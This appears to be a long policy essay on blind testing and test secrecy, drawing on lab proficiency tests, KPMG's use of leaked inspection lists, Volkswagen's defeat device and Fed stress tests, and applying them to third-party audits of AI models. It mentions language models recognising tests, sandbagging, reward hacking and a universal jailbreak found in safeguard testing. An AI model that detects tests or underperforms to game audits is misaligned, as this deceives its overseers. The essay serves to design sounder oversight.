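The US Environmental Protection Agency's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes a smaller comparison that the agency ran for laboratories that measure lead in homes. The agency recruited 12 of the laboratories' clients, mostly inspectors who regularly sent in dust wipes and paint chips, to hide test samples among their normal ones in three rounds. The hidden samples came from the same batches as a recent declared test, and the first hidden round was generally within 30 days of that test.

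Every participating laboratory had passed the declared test. In the disguised rounds, 29 results, or about 11%, fell outside the acceptable range. If every result had an 11% chance of falling outside that range, all 31 declared results would have been inside it only about 2% of the time. That calculation overstates the evidence, because most of the bad results came from a few laboratories, and each laboratory had analysed only one declared sample of each type.

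With extreme values removed, the average results were close to the targets in both kinds of test. For dust wipes, the spread of the disguised results was roughly twice that of the declared ones. This would be expected if laboratories take more care with declared samples, though extra handling by the clients could also have contributed. For paint, the spread did not differ significantly. Some of the extreme values were reporting errors, but EPA was right to examine them too, because a client would have relied on those numbers when deciding whether a home was contaminated.

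Both studies are about 25 years old and concern lead, so we can't infer from them how large the difference is today or in other fields. They show that an identical sample can produce a worse result when the laboratory doesn't recognise it as a test. Part of the difference may come from ordinary labelling or data-entry mistakes that staff have more reason to catch in a declared test. These mistakes also matter to anyone who relies on the laboratory's routine work.

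### Blind testing at the Houston crime laboratory

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, introduced blind tests in six of its sections. A separate quality division created test cases and submitted them as if they came from the police. It submitted 973 cases between September 2015 and the end of 2018, and analysts had completed 901 of them by the end of that period.

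Analysts completed all 901 tests satisfactorily, but the grading was sometimes lenient. For instance, an analyst who found no fingerprint on an object still passed if they had used the correct sequence of techniques. Two of the satisfactory results also revealed weaknesses in the laboratory's procedures. In one case, an analyst had captured only part of some text messages from a phone, and in the other, staff in the drugs section had missed a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination.

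Houston did not also send the same material as a declared test, so its results don't show how much disguising the samples mattered. A 1977 national study made that comparison and, according to Hundl and colleagues, found more false positives and more false negatives on the blind samples.

Analysts recognised 51 of Houston's blind cases as tests. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer. Several blood samples had consecutive case numbers and were in the same batch. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples gave almost identical readings. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and another analyst received a crowbar with fingerprints in places where nobody would normally hold it. Language models can recognise tests from similarly small clues.

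The laboratory gave analysts a coffee-shop gift card for each blind test they correctly identified and fined them a dollar for each wrong guess. This made analysts more suspicious, but it also helped the quality division disguise the tests better. The division began writing messily or with the wrong hand, and obtained real drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy. By 2018, it wanted blind tests to make up about 5% of each section's monthly casework. At that rate, analysts may work more carefully on every case, which would improve the laboratory's real work as well as its score.

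A secret test can still be too easy. Scurich and Albright report that error rates on Collaborative Testing Services' firearms tests are usually 1% or less, and that the company's president acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. Disguising an easy test would prevent special treatment, but a high score still wouldn't show that an examiner can handle difficult evidence.

### Why blind testing remains uncommon

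*Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020) reports that most forensic laboratories rely entirely on declared tests, though some, mainly federal ones, have adopted blind tests. Whetton considers blind testing impractical for routine use and better suited to occasional checks on the general state of a field.

Materials are expensive only for some kinds of test. In 2018 Houston spent $28,901 on blind samples for toxicology, mostly for tubes of blood with known alcohol concentrations, compared with $1,765 on declared tests from outside providers. Its blind firearms tests cost nothing in supplies because the laboratory made them itself. Staff time matters more, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time employees.

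Some material is very hard to disguise. The EPA study used finely ground paint, whereas inspectors usually send larger chips with pieces of the wall attached. Clients therefore had to describe the ground paint as paint from brick or concrete, or as dust contaminated by paint. EPA left out soil because its soil test samples weighed 1 gram, while ordinary soil samples weigh 5 to 10 grams.

A blind test also needs help from someone who normally sends the laboratory work. EPA had trouble recruiting clients, many of them small organisations with few samples, and had to reimburse them for the analyses. In Houston, the police let the quality division create case numbers in their computer systems, and several officers let it submit requests in their names. The division told these officers about each request so that they would not expose the test if an analyst called with a question. *Solving Daubert's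 Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* adds that Houston has case managers who handle communication between analysts and the people requesting tests, and describes this arrangement as a precondition for blind testing.

Invented evidence can cause legal problems if it gets into real records. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, lists eight main challenges that laboratory staff identified, including preventing the release of test results as real cases. Houston used an internal database to keep its test DNA profiles out of the national one. For fingerprints, it registered staff members' prints under false names in the local database. Their real names were already in the state and federal databases, so Houston could not use cases that required searching those, and it limited the fingerprint tests to property and other nonviolent crimes.

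Analysts may be a smaller obstacle to blind testing. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*, a survey of 338 fingerprint examiners, found that they had no particularly strong views on it. Examiners whose laboratories already used blind testing were significantly more positive, perhaps because experience had reassured them or because laboratories with willing staff are more likely to introduce it.

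## What audit inspectors, vehicle regulators and bank supervisors keep secret

If a test is too difficult to disguise as ordinary work, a regulator can announce a check without revealing exactly what it will examine. American audit inspectors do this when they choose which audits to examine. Vehicle regulators used to publish their whole test, and Volkswagen exploited that. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept many details of its bank stress tests secret for years and is now publishing them.

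### The inspection lists that reached KPMG

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, audits the accounts of public companies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects some of each firm's audits. It uses confidential analyses to choose the audits, then tells the firm which ones it chose. Its inspectors question the audit team and read the workpapers, where the team records what it checked and why it accepted the client's figures.

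The following account comes from *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. KPMG admitted the facts. In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. KPMG wanted better results, and in 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB team that inspected it. Sweet brought confidential documents with him, including the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, the focus of each inspection and the criteria for choosing audits. He testified that the day after he started, a senior partner told him to remember where his paycheck came from.

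Professional standards gave audit teams up to 45 days after issuing a report to assemble the final workpapers, after which KPMG locked them. When the 2015 list arrived, it was too late to change most of the files on it, because KPMG had already locked all but two. Sweet instead told some partners why the PCAOB had picked their audits, so that they could prepare better answers for the inspectors. He also gave the selection criteria to a consultant KPMG had hired to predict the 2016 inspections.

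The next leak came in March 2016, when Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader who had just missed a promotion, called a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its reports on these clients, but the 45 days had not run out, so there was still time to act. Sweet and others reviewed the workpapers of seven banks on the list and proposed changes to the audit teams. To hide the reason, a partner told colleagues that the work was part of a routine programme covering 35 banking clients.

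KPMG's results improved so much that one of the partners involved worried about how to explain a relapse if the next year's list did not arrive. Inspectors had often criticised KPMG's audits of the allowance for loan losses, the money a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. In 2016 they made no comments on the general part of that allowance, and they said two of the audits Sweet had reviewed were unusually good. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the work on the allowance at six of them.

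Suppose that none of the seven reviewed banks had a deficiency of this kind, so that all six deficiencies were among the replacements. If chance alone decided which of the 17 banks had the deficiencies, this would happen only about 2% of the time. This is good evidence that the leak changed the result, though the replacements may have been harder audits, and the clean result for the seven banks covered only the general allowance. KPMG could legitimately have reviewed every client's file before locking it, but it concentrated on the files it knew inspectors would read, which made the inspected audits unrepresentative of the rest.

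In February 2017 Wada passed on what seemed to be the final list for that year, which named 47 audits. These audits were still under way, so KPMG could have improved them much more than those on the earlier lists. But when Sweet warned one of the partners that her audit would be inspected, the partner suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB before anyone changed the relevant workpapers.

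KPMG paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty covered both the illicit use of PCAOB data and cheating on internal training exams. Staff had shared answers, and some had lowered the pass mark by editing a number in the exam's web address. The SEC charged six people for their part in leaking the data. The PCAOB (2022) later fined KPMG's former vice chair of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved, then its largest penalty for an individual in a settled case.

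KPMG now locks its electronic workpapers within two business days of issuing a report, and in 2024 the PCAOB adopted a 14-day limit for all firms. A shorter window protects the inspection even if someone leaks the list of audits to be inspected, as the failed attempt to use the 2015 list shows. It would not have helped in 2017, when KPMG had the list before finishing the audits. An AI auditor could similarly have the developer deposit copies of its records with a third party before the developer learns which ones the auditor will read.

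### Volkswagen and the published test

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests without any leaked information. Regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. They had good reasons to publish the pattern, since every manufacturer faced the same test, any laboratory could repeat it, and engineers knew what they had to achieve. But publishing it also made the test easy for a car's software to detect, because a car that follows the pattern exactly while its steering wheel stays still is almost certainly on rollers.

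In September 2015 EPA issued a notice accusing Volkswagen of exploiting this in about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States. Software in the cars used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to recognise a test. It ran the emission controls fully during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty in the United States and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

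Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, which suggests that the standard was achievable in normal driving and that the discrepancy was not simply due to an easy laboratory test.

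Regulators then made their tests less predictable. A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests to its usual ones but declined to say what they would be. The European Union introduced the Real Driving Emissions test, which new models have had to pass since September 2017. A driver takes the car on town, country and motorway roads for 90 to 120 minutes with portable equipment attached. Traffic, hills and weather make each trip different, so software has no fixed pattern to recognise.

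The European rules for on-road testing publish the range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that count as a valid trip, so a manufacturer could still weaken emissions controls outside that range. On-road results are also less precise than laboratory results. The EU initially let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly to allow for measurement error and partly to give manufacturers time to adapt. A regulator that varies its test may therefore need a looser limit or more measurements.

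### What banks know about their stress tests

In a stress test, the Federal Reserve estimates how much capital a large bank would lose in a severe recession. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs its losses. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), staff write a scenario with, for example, falling house prices and rising unemployment. They feed this and the bank's data into 21 models, which project the bank's income, losses and capital over nine quarters.

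The test result affects how much capital the bank must hold. Its stress capital buffer is the fall from its starting capital ratio to the lowest projected one, plus a year of planned dividends, all as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. A bank that starts at 12%, falls to 9% in the test and plans dividends worth 0.5% has a buffer of 3.5%. If it reduces the projected fall by one percentage point without becoming safer, its buffer drops to 2.5%, which is the minimum.

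Banks have long known part of their stress tests. The Federal Reserve gave them the scenario by 15 February each year but applied it to their balance sheets as of 31 December, so they learned it too late to change most of what was tested. Since 2019 the Federal Reserve has also published some information about the structure of its models and their main variables, though not enough for banks to predict their results accurately.

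Some banks gamed the test anyway. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who previously led its supervision of banks, describes one method in a speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). In the late 2010s, banks bought short-term financial contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. For some banks, they reduced projected losses by billions of dollars. But a bank would have to keep renewing the contracts, and they would become prohibitively expensive as a real recession began.

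### The argument over publishing the models

Banking trade groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, objecting that banks could not see or comment on important parts of a test that determined their capital requirements. The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, largely agreed. Volkova's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* quotes her criticism of the test's limited transparency, its unreasonable changes from year to year and the lack of meaningful appeal. If a bank's requirement rises unexpectedly and it hasn't seen the model's equations, it may be unable to tell whether it took on more risk or the model was wrong, and it can't easily challenge the result.

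In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models' equations, variables and coefficients, and to invite comments every year on the scenarios and important changes to the models. It expected outside experts to find ways to improve the models, banks to plan better and investors to judge a bank's risks more accurately. These benefits don't depend on banks being honest, because an academic can find an error in a published model even if every bank is trying to exploit the model.

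Barr voted against the proposal and gave ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He expects banks to move into assets whose risks the Federal Reserve's models underestimate. If many banks do this, they will own similar assets and could all lose money at the same time. Banks may also neglect their own risk models and concentrate on the Federal Reserve's, which he calls a "model monoculture".

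Some of Barr's other objections would apply even if no bank gamed the test. Banks will complain about models that overestimate their losses and keep quiet about those that underestimate them, so the comments may gradually push requirements down. A slow comment process may also stop staff from updating the models when new risks appear. His speech cites Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies whose stress tests became formulaic and missed growing risks before the 2008 financial crisis. If publication turns out to be a mistake, the Federal Reserve can't make the models secret again until it has changed them substantially.

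Barr also calculates that the proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, equivalent to about $115 billion. This is the effect of changes that the Federal Reserve proposed along with publication, not of gaming. The Federal Reserve expected a change to its revenue model to offset most of the effect, but Barr doubts that the offset will last. He notes that the Federal Reserve accepts in its proposal that gaming will increase but doesn't estimate by how much. Without such an estimate, it is hard to tell whether the benefits of disclosure outweigh the drawbacks.

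### The cost of secrecy in banks' caution

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams use a theoretical model to compare the harm from gaming with a cost of secrecy. A bank that knows the regulator's stress-test model can choose risky investments that will pass the test but are bad for society. But if the bank doesn't know the model, it may avoid investments that would benefit society for fear of failing.

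Suppose (with invented numbers) that a bank would earn 2 from a type of loan, and that failing the test because of these loans would cost it 10. If the bank thinks there is a 30% chance that the hidden model will rate the loans as too risky, the expected cost is 3, so it doesn't lend. This is a loss to the economy if the loans are good. If the regulator makes the test easier and the chance of failing falls to 15%, the expected cost is 1.5 and the bank lends again.

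Leitner and Williams find that making the test easier can solve the problem of excessive caution, but that some disclosure may still be better than complete secrecy, for example if a shortage of capital would not do much harm. Their result doesn't settle the dispute over the Federal Reserve's models, because it depends on how harmful a shortage would be and how eager banks are to take risks.

Both sides also expect disclosure to make banks less cautious, but they disagree about whether banks are too cautious now. Large banks had complained that an unpredictable test led them to hold more capital and pay less to shareholders, which is roughly the drawback that Leitner and Williams describe. Barr, however, lists smaller voluntary capital cushions among the dangers of disclosure. Similarly, an AI developer that doesn't know how an auditor will grade responses to borderline requests may train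 its model to refuse many harmless requests, such as ordinary questions about medicines.

### Where the disclosure rules stand

On 4 February 2026 the Federal Reserve finalised that year's stress test scenarios and voted to keep banks' existing stress capital buffers until 2027 (Bloomberg, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026). It wanted public comments on its models before using them to calculate new buffers. Barr dissented because the old buffers did not reflect the banks' current risks (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026). One advantage of the freeze was that no bank could reduce its buffer by gaming the 2026 test.

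In that test, the largest banks' total capital fell by less than in any year since the 2020 reforms, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). This is poor evidence of gaming, since the banks had little to gain and Barr had already called the proposed scenario one of the milder ones.

The Federal Reserve adopted its final rules on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They are broadly the same as the 2025 proposals, and Barr again cast the only vote against (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The public can now comment each year on scenarios and important model changes. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sets of market shocks, and the larger loss will count. On 3 December the trade groups told the court that they were dropping their lawsuit (Hill, 2026, *Bank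 Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's two most recent results, and it expects this to halve the changes in requirements from year to year. Averaging would have that effect if results vary independently. With results x₁, x₂ and x₃ in three successive years, the average changes by (x₃ − x₁)/2, which is typically half as large as the change between two single results. Averaging also spreads the bank's benefit from a successful trick over two years, without reducing the total.

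The 2025 proposal moved the date of the tested balance sheets from 31 December to 30 September to make time for comments on the scenarios. If the draft scenario appears after that date, banks can't rearrange those balance sheets in response. This works like KPMG's earlier lock on its workpapers. The date doesn't stop banks from studying the models all year and choosing their assets accordingly.

### Lazear's model

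In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear worked out when a regulator should announce what it will check. His main example is police who can watch only some roads. If they announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they keep it secret, drivers obey the limit on every road when the expected fine is larger than the benefit of speeding, and on none when it is smaller.

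The same reasoning applies to a developer preparing for an audit. Let N be the number of classes of dangerous request, n the number the auditor will test, c the cost of making the model safe in one class, and K the penalty for failing in a tested class. Preparation always works, and K is greater than c. If the auditor announces the n classes, the developer prepares exactly those. If the auditor keeps them secret, each class has an n/N chance of being in the test, so the developer prepares all N classes when

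(n/N) × K > c

and none when the expected penalty is below the cost. Suppose that there are 100 classes, that the auditor can test 10, and that preparing one class costs 1.

| Penalty for each failed class | Expected penalty for each unprepared class under secrecy | Classes prepared under secrecy | Classes prepared after an announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 100 | 10 |

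The announcement produces more safety with the lower penalty, because the developer prepares 10 classes rather than none, but secrecy produces ten times as much with the higher one. Lowering the cost of preparation has the same effect as raising the penalty. If the cost per class fell from 1 to 0.4, the developer would prepare all 100 classes under secrecy even with a penalty of 5. Lazear applies this to schools, where pupils who find learning difficult may learn more if they know what will be on the exam, while those who learn easily do better without knowing.

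An auditor can also disclose only part of its selection. If the penalty is 5, it could publish a list of 40 classes and draw its 10 from that list. Each listed class then has a 25% chance of selection and an expected penalty of 1.25, so the developer prepares all 40, four times as many as if it knew the exact 10.

The model assumes that preparing for a check makes the party under test safer. A driver who sees a police car slows down, but a developer may block only the exact prompts it knows about. Announcing exact test items therefore produces less safety than the table suggests, and naming broad classes is less risky. The model also assumes that the party under test can't detect the check. Volkswagen's software could, much as a radar detector lets a driver slow down only near the police, even if nobody has announced where they are.

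Lazear asks which policy produces more effort, but an audit usually also has to measure how the model performs. If the penalty is 5 and the classes are secret, the developer prepares for none of them, but the auditor's 10 classes still give a fair estimate of the model's performance across all 100. If the auditor announces the 10 classes beforehand, they no longer give a fair estimate for all 100, so the auditor should report the result only for the announced classes.

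### What to announce and what to hide

Secrecy about what will be checked works best when the checked items represent a larger domain and the tested party can realistically prepare for all of it. PCAOB inspections meet both conditions because the inspected audits represent the firm's other audits, and clients already pay the firm to do all of them properly. Emissions tests also met both conditions, since the laboratory test represented ordinary driving and at least one manufacturer had a diesel that generally stayed within the limit on the road.

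Bank stress tests are a harder case. The scenario stands for every crisis that might happen, and a bank can prepare for all of them only by holding more capital or taking fewer risks, which may mean lending less. Barr's own alternative would keep the models secret but stop using the results to set capital buffers, and rely on fixed rules for similar protection. This would reduce the reward for gaming and the fear that makes banks too cautious. He accepts that the fixed rules would fit individual banks less well.

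Disclosure works better when the listed requirements are themselves the goal. American laboratories, for example, must keep their testing records for at least two years. A laboratory that keeps them only because it expects an inspector to ask has still done what the regulator wanted. An AI auditor could announce that it will check whether the developer logs incidents, has a named person who can shut a model down, and tests its backup procedures. It should still hide which incidents it will trace through the log, because it uses them as a sample to judge the rest.

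In Lazear's condition, K is zero if failing a voluntary audit has no consequences, so a developer has no reason to prepare, whether or not it knows what the auditor will test. Secrecy can still keep the developer from gaming the measurement, but the result gives the developer a reason to make its system safer only if a customer, insurer or regulator acts on it.

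## What AI testing agreements, guidelines and laws restrict today

American medical laboratories follow a federal reporting-date rule, but AI auditors mostly work under private contracts and voluntary guidelines. Some governments have begun to require AI audits. Most published rules control what an auditor may tell outsiders about a developer, and far fewer control what the developer may learn about the test.

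### The contract terms OpenAI has published

Outsiders seldom see audit contracts. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. In November 2025, OpenAI published three contract excerpts, which it calls illustrative, in its post on external testing. Two use "Supplier" for the auditor and the third uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party", so they probably come from more than one form of agreement.

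In the excerpts, confidential information includes whatever the auditor learns about OpenAI's business, products and research, the auditor's own "Work Product", the terms of the agreement and the outputs of unreleased models. The auditor may use this information only to perform services for OpenAI, apart from a limited right to use its work product for research, teaching and publication.

The excerpts don't define work product, so it is unclear whether the term covers test questions written during an engagement. For example, an auditor might bring the 150 virology questions from the earlier example and write 30 more during the engagement. The contract exempts information that the auditor can show it already had, so dated copies should protect its right to reuse the 150. If the 30 new questions count as work product, the auditor can't freely show them to third parties, but nothing in the excerpts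 stops OpenAI, the company being tested, from reading them.

OpenAI might also own the new questions, as it owned the FrontierMath problems it commissioned. Under one excerpt, the auditor "retains, or OpenAI licenses back" the right to use its work product for research, which implies that in some contracts the rights go to OpenAI first. An auditor that plans to reuse its questions on other companies' models should settle who owns them before writing them.

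The terms of the agreement are confidential, so an auditor that persuaded OpenAI to accept an embargo might need permission to mention it. Readers of the audit report would then not know whether OpenAI had agreed to stay away from the test. Epoch AI had a similar problem when its contract stopped it from disclosing OpenAI's funding.

In the excerpts, OpenAI doesn't promise to avoid seeing test items, grading criteria or provisional results before the assessment closes. The third excerpt might still protect an auditor's secrets, because its terms "Disclosing Party" and "Receiving Party" could each apply to either side. OpenAI might then have to keep the auditor's questions from outsiders, but such a duty doesn't normally stop the recipient from reading the questions, and a developer that has read them can prepare for the test.

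The excerpts are only weak evidence about the full contracts, because OpenAI chose them to explain its rules on confidentiality and publication. Clauses on test material may be elsewhere. OpenAI says in the same post that it gave auditors "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it agreed not to store their prompts or the model's answers. Some auditors therefore had protection that the excerpts don't show.

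### Who approves the report

Under OpenAI's published terms, an auditor may publish its work only if the use is non-commercial, the work reveals no confidential information without permission, and OpenAI approves in writing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit its reasons for refusing.

A right of approval weakens an embargo if OpenAI receives the draft findings while it can still change the model and ask for another test run.

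Approval matters most for models that the public can't use. Confidential outputs are those of models, "including versions and snapshots thereof", that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. The third excerpt exempts results from a generally available version, so an auditor with that contract could repeat its test after launch and publish the results. Developers don't normally release versions without safeguards, so the auditor couldn't do this with those versions, and the developer could keep control of their results after launch.

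Other arrangements give the developer less power. METR didn't ask the companies in its pilot to approve the public report. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, has published the principles it applies to every assessment. It shows its reports to developers in advance so they can point out confidential business information. Developers have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". SecureBio indicates whether any redaction it makes materially affects its conclusions.

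These principles would be hard to reconcile with an unlimited right of approval like the one in OpenAI's excerpts. But SecureBio has published its own report on its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the two organisations have evidently found terms that allow publication. A contract could avoid the conflict by limiting the developer's objections to specific grounds, such as a trade secret, a security risk or a factual error.

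### Guidelines written by developers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's member companies use outside assessors, and presents these practices as emerging, not as standards. It says assessors should follow strict data-handling procedures, keep to confidentiality agreements and control access to sensitive information, and should show they can do this before they receive any. Developers should provide "only the minimum information necessary" and protect their training data and model weights. The report has no corresponding rule to keep an assessor's test material from the developer.

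Such a rule would be pointless for some of the work the Forum describes. An assessor who repeats a developer's own test to confirm the result needs the developer's exact prompts and scoring rules, so the assessor has nothing to hide from the developer. There is also little to hide when a developer hires a biologist to design a test for its internal use. The lack of such a rule matters when outside assessors use their own methods to check the developer's safety conclusions. The Forum wants these assessors to choose their methods independently, but a developer that learns the method in advance can prepare for it.

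The Forum also recommends "iterative feedback cycles" when outsiders review a developer's whole safety argument. This is sensible when reviewing reasoning, since the developer can explain unclear steps. But in a test of the model, similar feedback could show the developer which questions the model is failing.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) comes closer to a rule on test material. It recommends that evaluators "prefer private or newly constructed tasks where possible" and check whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. This is meant to prevent contamination, which OpenAI considers most serious for public or reused benchmarks. The advice does not limit what OpenAI's staff may do with the tasks once they reach the company's servers, so a new task is secure for its first run but not necessarily for a retest.

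The playbook lists five hazards that can distort a score: contamination, refusals, broken problems, sandbagging, and reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the test to get credit. It doesn't list a developer's advance knowledge of the test, even though a contamination check would miss a filter written for leaked questions.

One example in the playbook shows that a test can be useful even if the developer knows the questions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 with malicious requests that OpenAI had provided. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got harmful answers to all of these requests, and built software to apply it automatically. This finding is convincing because the safeguards failed even though OpenAI could have prepared for the requests. If the attack had failed, the result would have been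 much less convincing, because those requests alone could not show whether the safeguards also worked against others.

A leak of test questions generally casts doubt on the result the developer wanted. An auditor that has to use questions the developer already knows can therefore still report failures with confidence, but before reporting a success, it should test with questions the developer hasn't seen.

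### Guidelines written by evaluators and governments

In late 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum announced AEF-1, a new standard for independent evaluations, at a launch event with speakers from METR, Transluce, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and the auditing institute AVERI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a first version of the standard, updated on 4 December 2025, under the title "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations".

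*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of those conditions as "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, groups the main requirements of AEF-1 under access and resources, conflicts of interest, freedom of analysis, transparent methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio says the last of these covers hazardous biological information and protected intellectual property.

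SecureBio lists its rules for withholding test items and solutions from developers as practices it follows in addition to AEF-1. This suggests that the standard doesn't require them, though SecureBio presents only key examples from AEF-1, not its full contents. If the standard doesn't require them, an evaluator could meet the minimum conditions for independence while giving the developer its answer key. The standard's emphasis on access is understandable, because an evaluator without enough access can't run a serious test, and access was what developers most often limited when members of the Forum wrote the standard.

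The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, published its first joint guidance in July 2026. The guidance tells evaluators that they can reduce the risk of contamination by keeping a benchmark's "questions and/or answers private". This step is optional, and the guidance doesn't specify whether it includes withholding them from the developer. The guidance covers only existing automated tests, not red teaming, tests of AI agents or the writing of new tests.

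The Network is much stricter about what evaluators may look at. An evaluator often has to try several prompts before a model shows what it can do, and using the final test items to pick the best prompt would inflate the score. The Network therefore recommends dividing the items into three non-overlapping groups.

| Group | Suggested size | Use | Example with 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory set | 2 to 5 items | Reading the model's answers and trying things by hand | 4 |
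| Tuning set | 70–80% | Adjusting prompts and settings | 146 |
| Evaluation set | 20–30% | The final reported score only | 50 |

Under the guidelines, evaluators should not look at the evaluation set during tuning. This is their closest rule to an embargo because it specifies what information is restricted and when the restriction ends, but it applies to the auditor's staff, not the developer.

An auditor could extend the same division to the developer by discussing the tuning items with the company's engineers to fix technical problems, and withholding the evaluation items from them until the audit ends. Using fewer items for the evaluation makes the result less precise. With 50 items and a true pass rate of 70%, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, twice as large as with all 200. An auditor that wants both open technical discussion and a precise result therefore has to write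 more items.

The Network's members haven't yet agreed on what evaluators should disclose, which UK AISI described as an open question after a meeting reported in February 2026. Canada's institute has since argued for as much transparency as possible, with exceptions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators explain why they developed a test, which risks it covers and in what contexts the results apply. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the exceptions as sensitive details that could lead to misuse or contamination, such as test data on weapons or cyberattacks and insights into jailbreaks. These recommendations cover publication, which normally happens after the assessment. They would protect test items that an auditor wants to reuse, but don't settle what the auditor may tell the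 developer during the test.

### Rules that bind the developer

The rule most directly aimed at developers is still only a proposal. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers commit not to view, retain or train on an audit's inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent. A ban on training alone would let engineers read the auditor's questions and write a filter for them. If the company promised only not to look at the questions during the audit, it could store them and use them to prepare its next model. The auditor could consent to exceptions, such as letting an engineer open one transcript to find out why the software crashed.

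A contract that bans a developer from viewing an auditor's questions would have to define "view", because developers monitor their services for misuse. An auditor's questions about viruses look like those of someone planning an attack, so an automated monitor may flag them and pass them to an employee. A strict ban would require the company to exempt the auditor's account from human review or have someone outside the model's development team handle the alerts.

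Another obstacle is that the developer may want assurance about the auditor's conduct while the evaluation is still running, as Bucknall and colleagues note. The developer could get some of this assurance by checking the logs after the assessment has closed. Waiting until then would protect the current result, but not questions that the auditor plans to reuse. It would also be too late to stop an auditor who was misusing a dangerous model, so a developer is unlikely to accept it for every kind of test.

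The proposed commitment covers only the model's inputs and outputs. It doesn't cover grading rules that an auditor sends to the company during scoping, or a provisional score that the auditor mentions in a meeting. The contract needs separate terms for these disclosures.

SecureBio's principles already include some of them. They combine limits on what SecureBio discloses with a ban on what developers may do.

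- SecureBio keeps a held-out set for its evaluations that it doesn't share with any outside organisation, and regularly compares models' results on it with their results on the other items.
- For the other private items, it doesn't give companies the solutions or scoring information.
- It reports overall summary statistics, so that developers can't identify and work on particular tasks.
- Companies may not train on any part of its evaluations.
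- It adds canary strings, unique markers that help it find out whether its tasks have leaked into public material.

If SecureBio runs the held-out set on a model that the developer hosts, the items stay secret only if the developer doesn't read or keep them, or if SecureBio has a technical way to hide them. SecureBio doesn't explain which protection it uses for this set, but its comparison of the held-out items with those a developer knew would help it notice if the developer had trained on the known ones.

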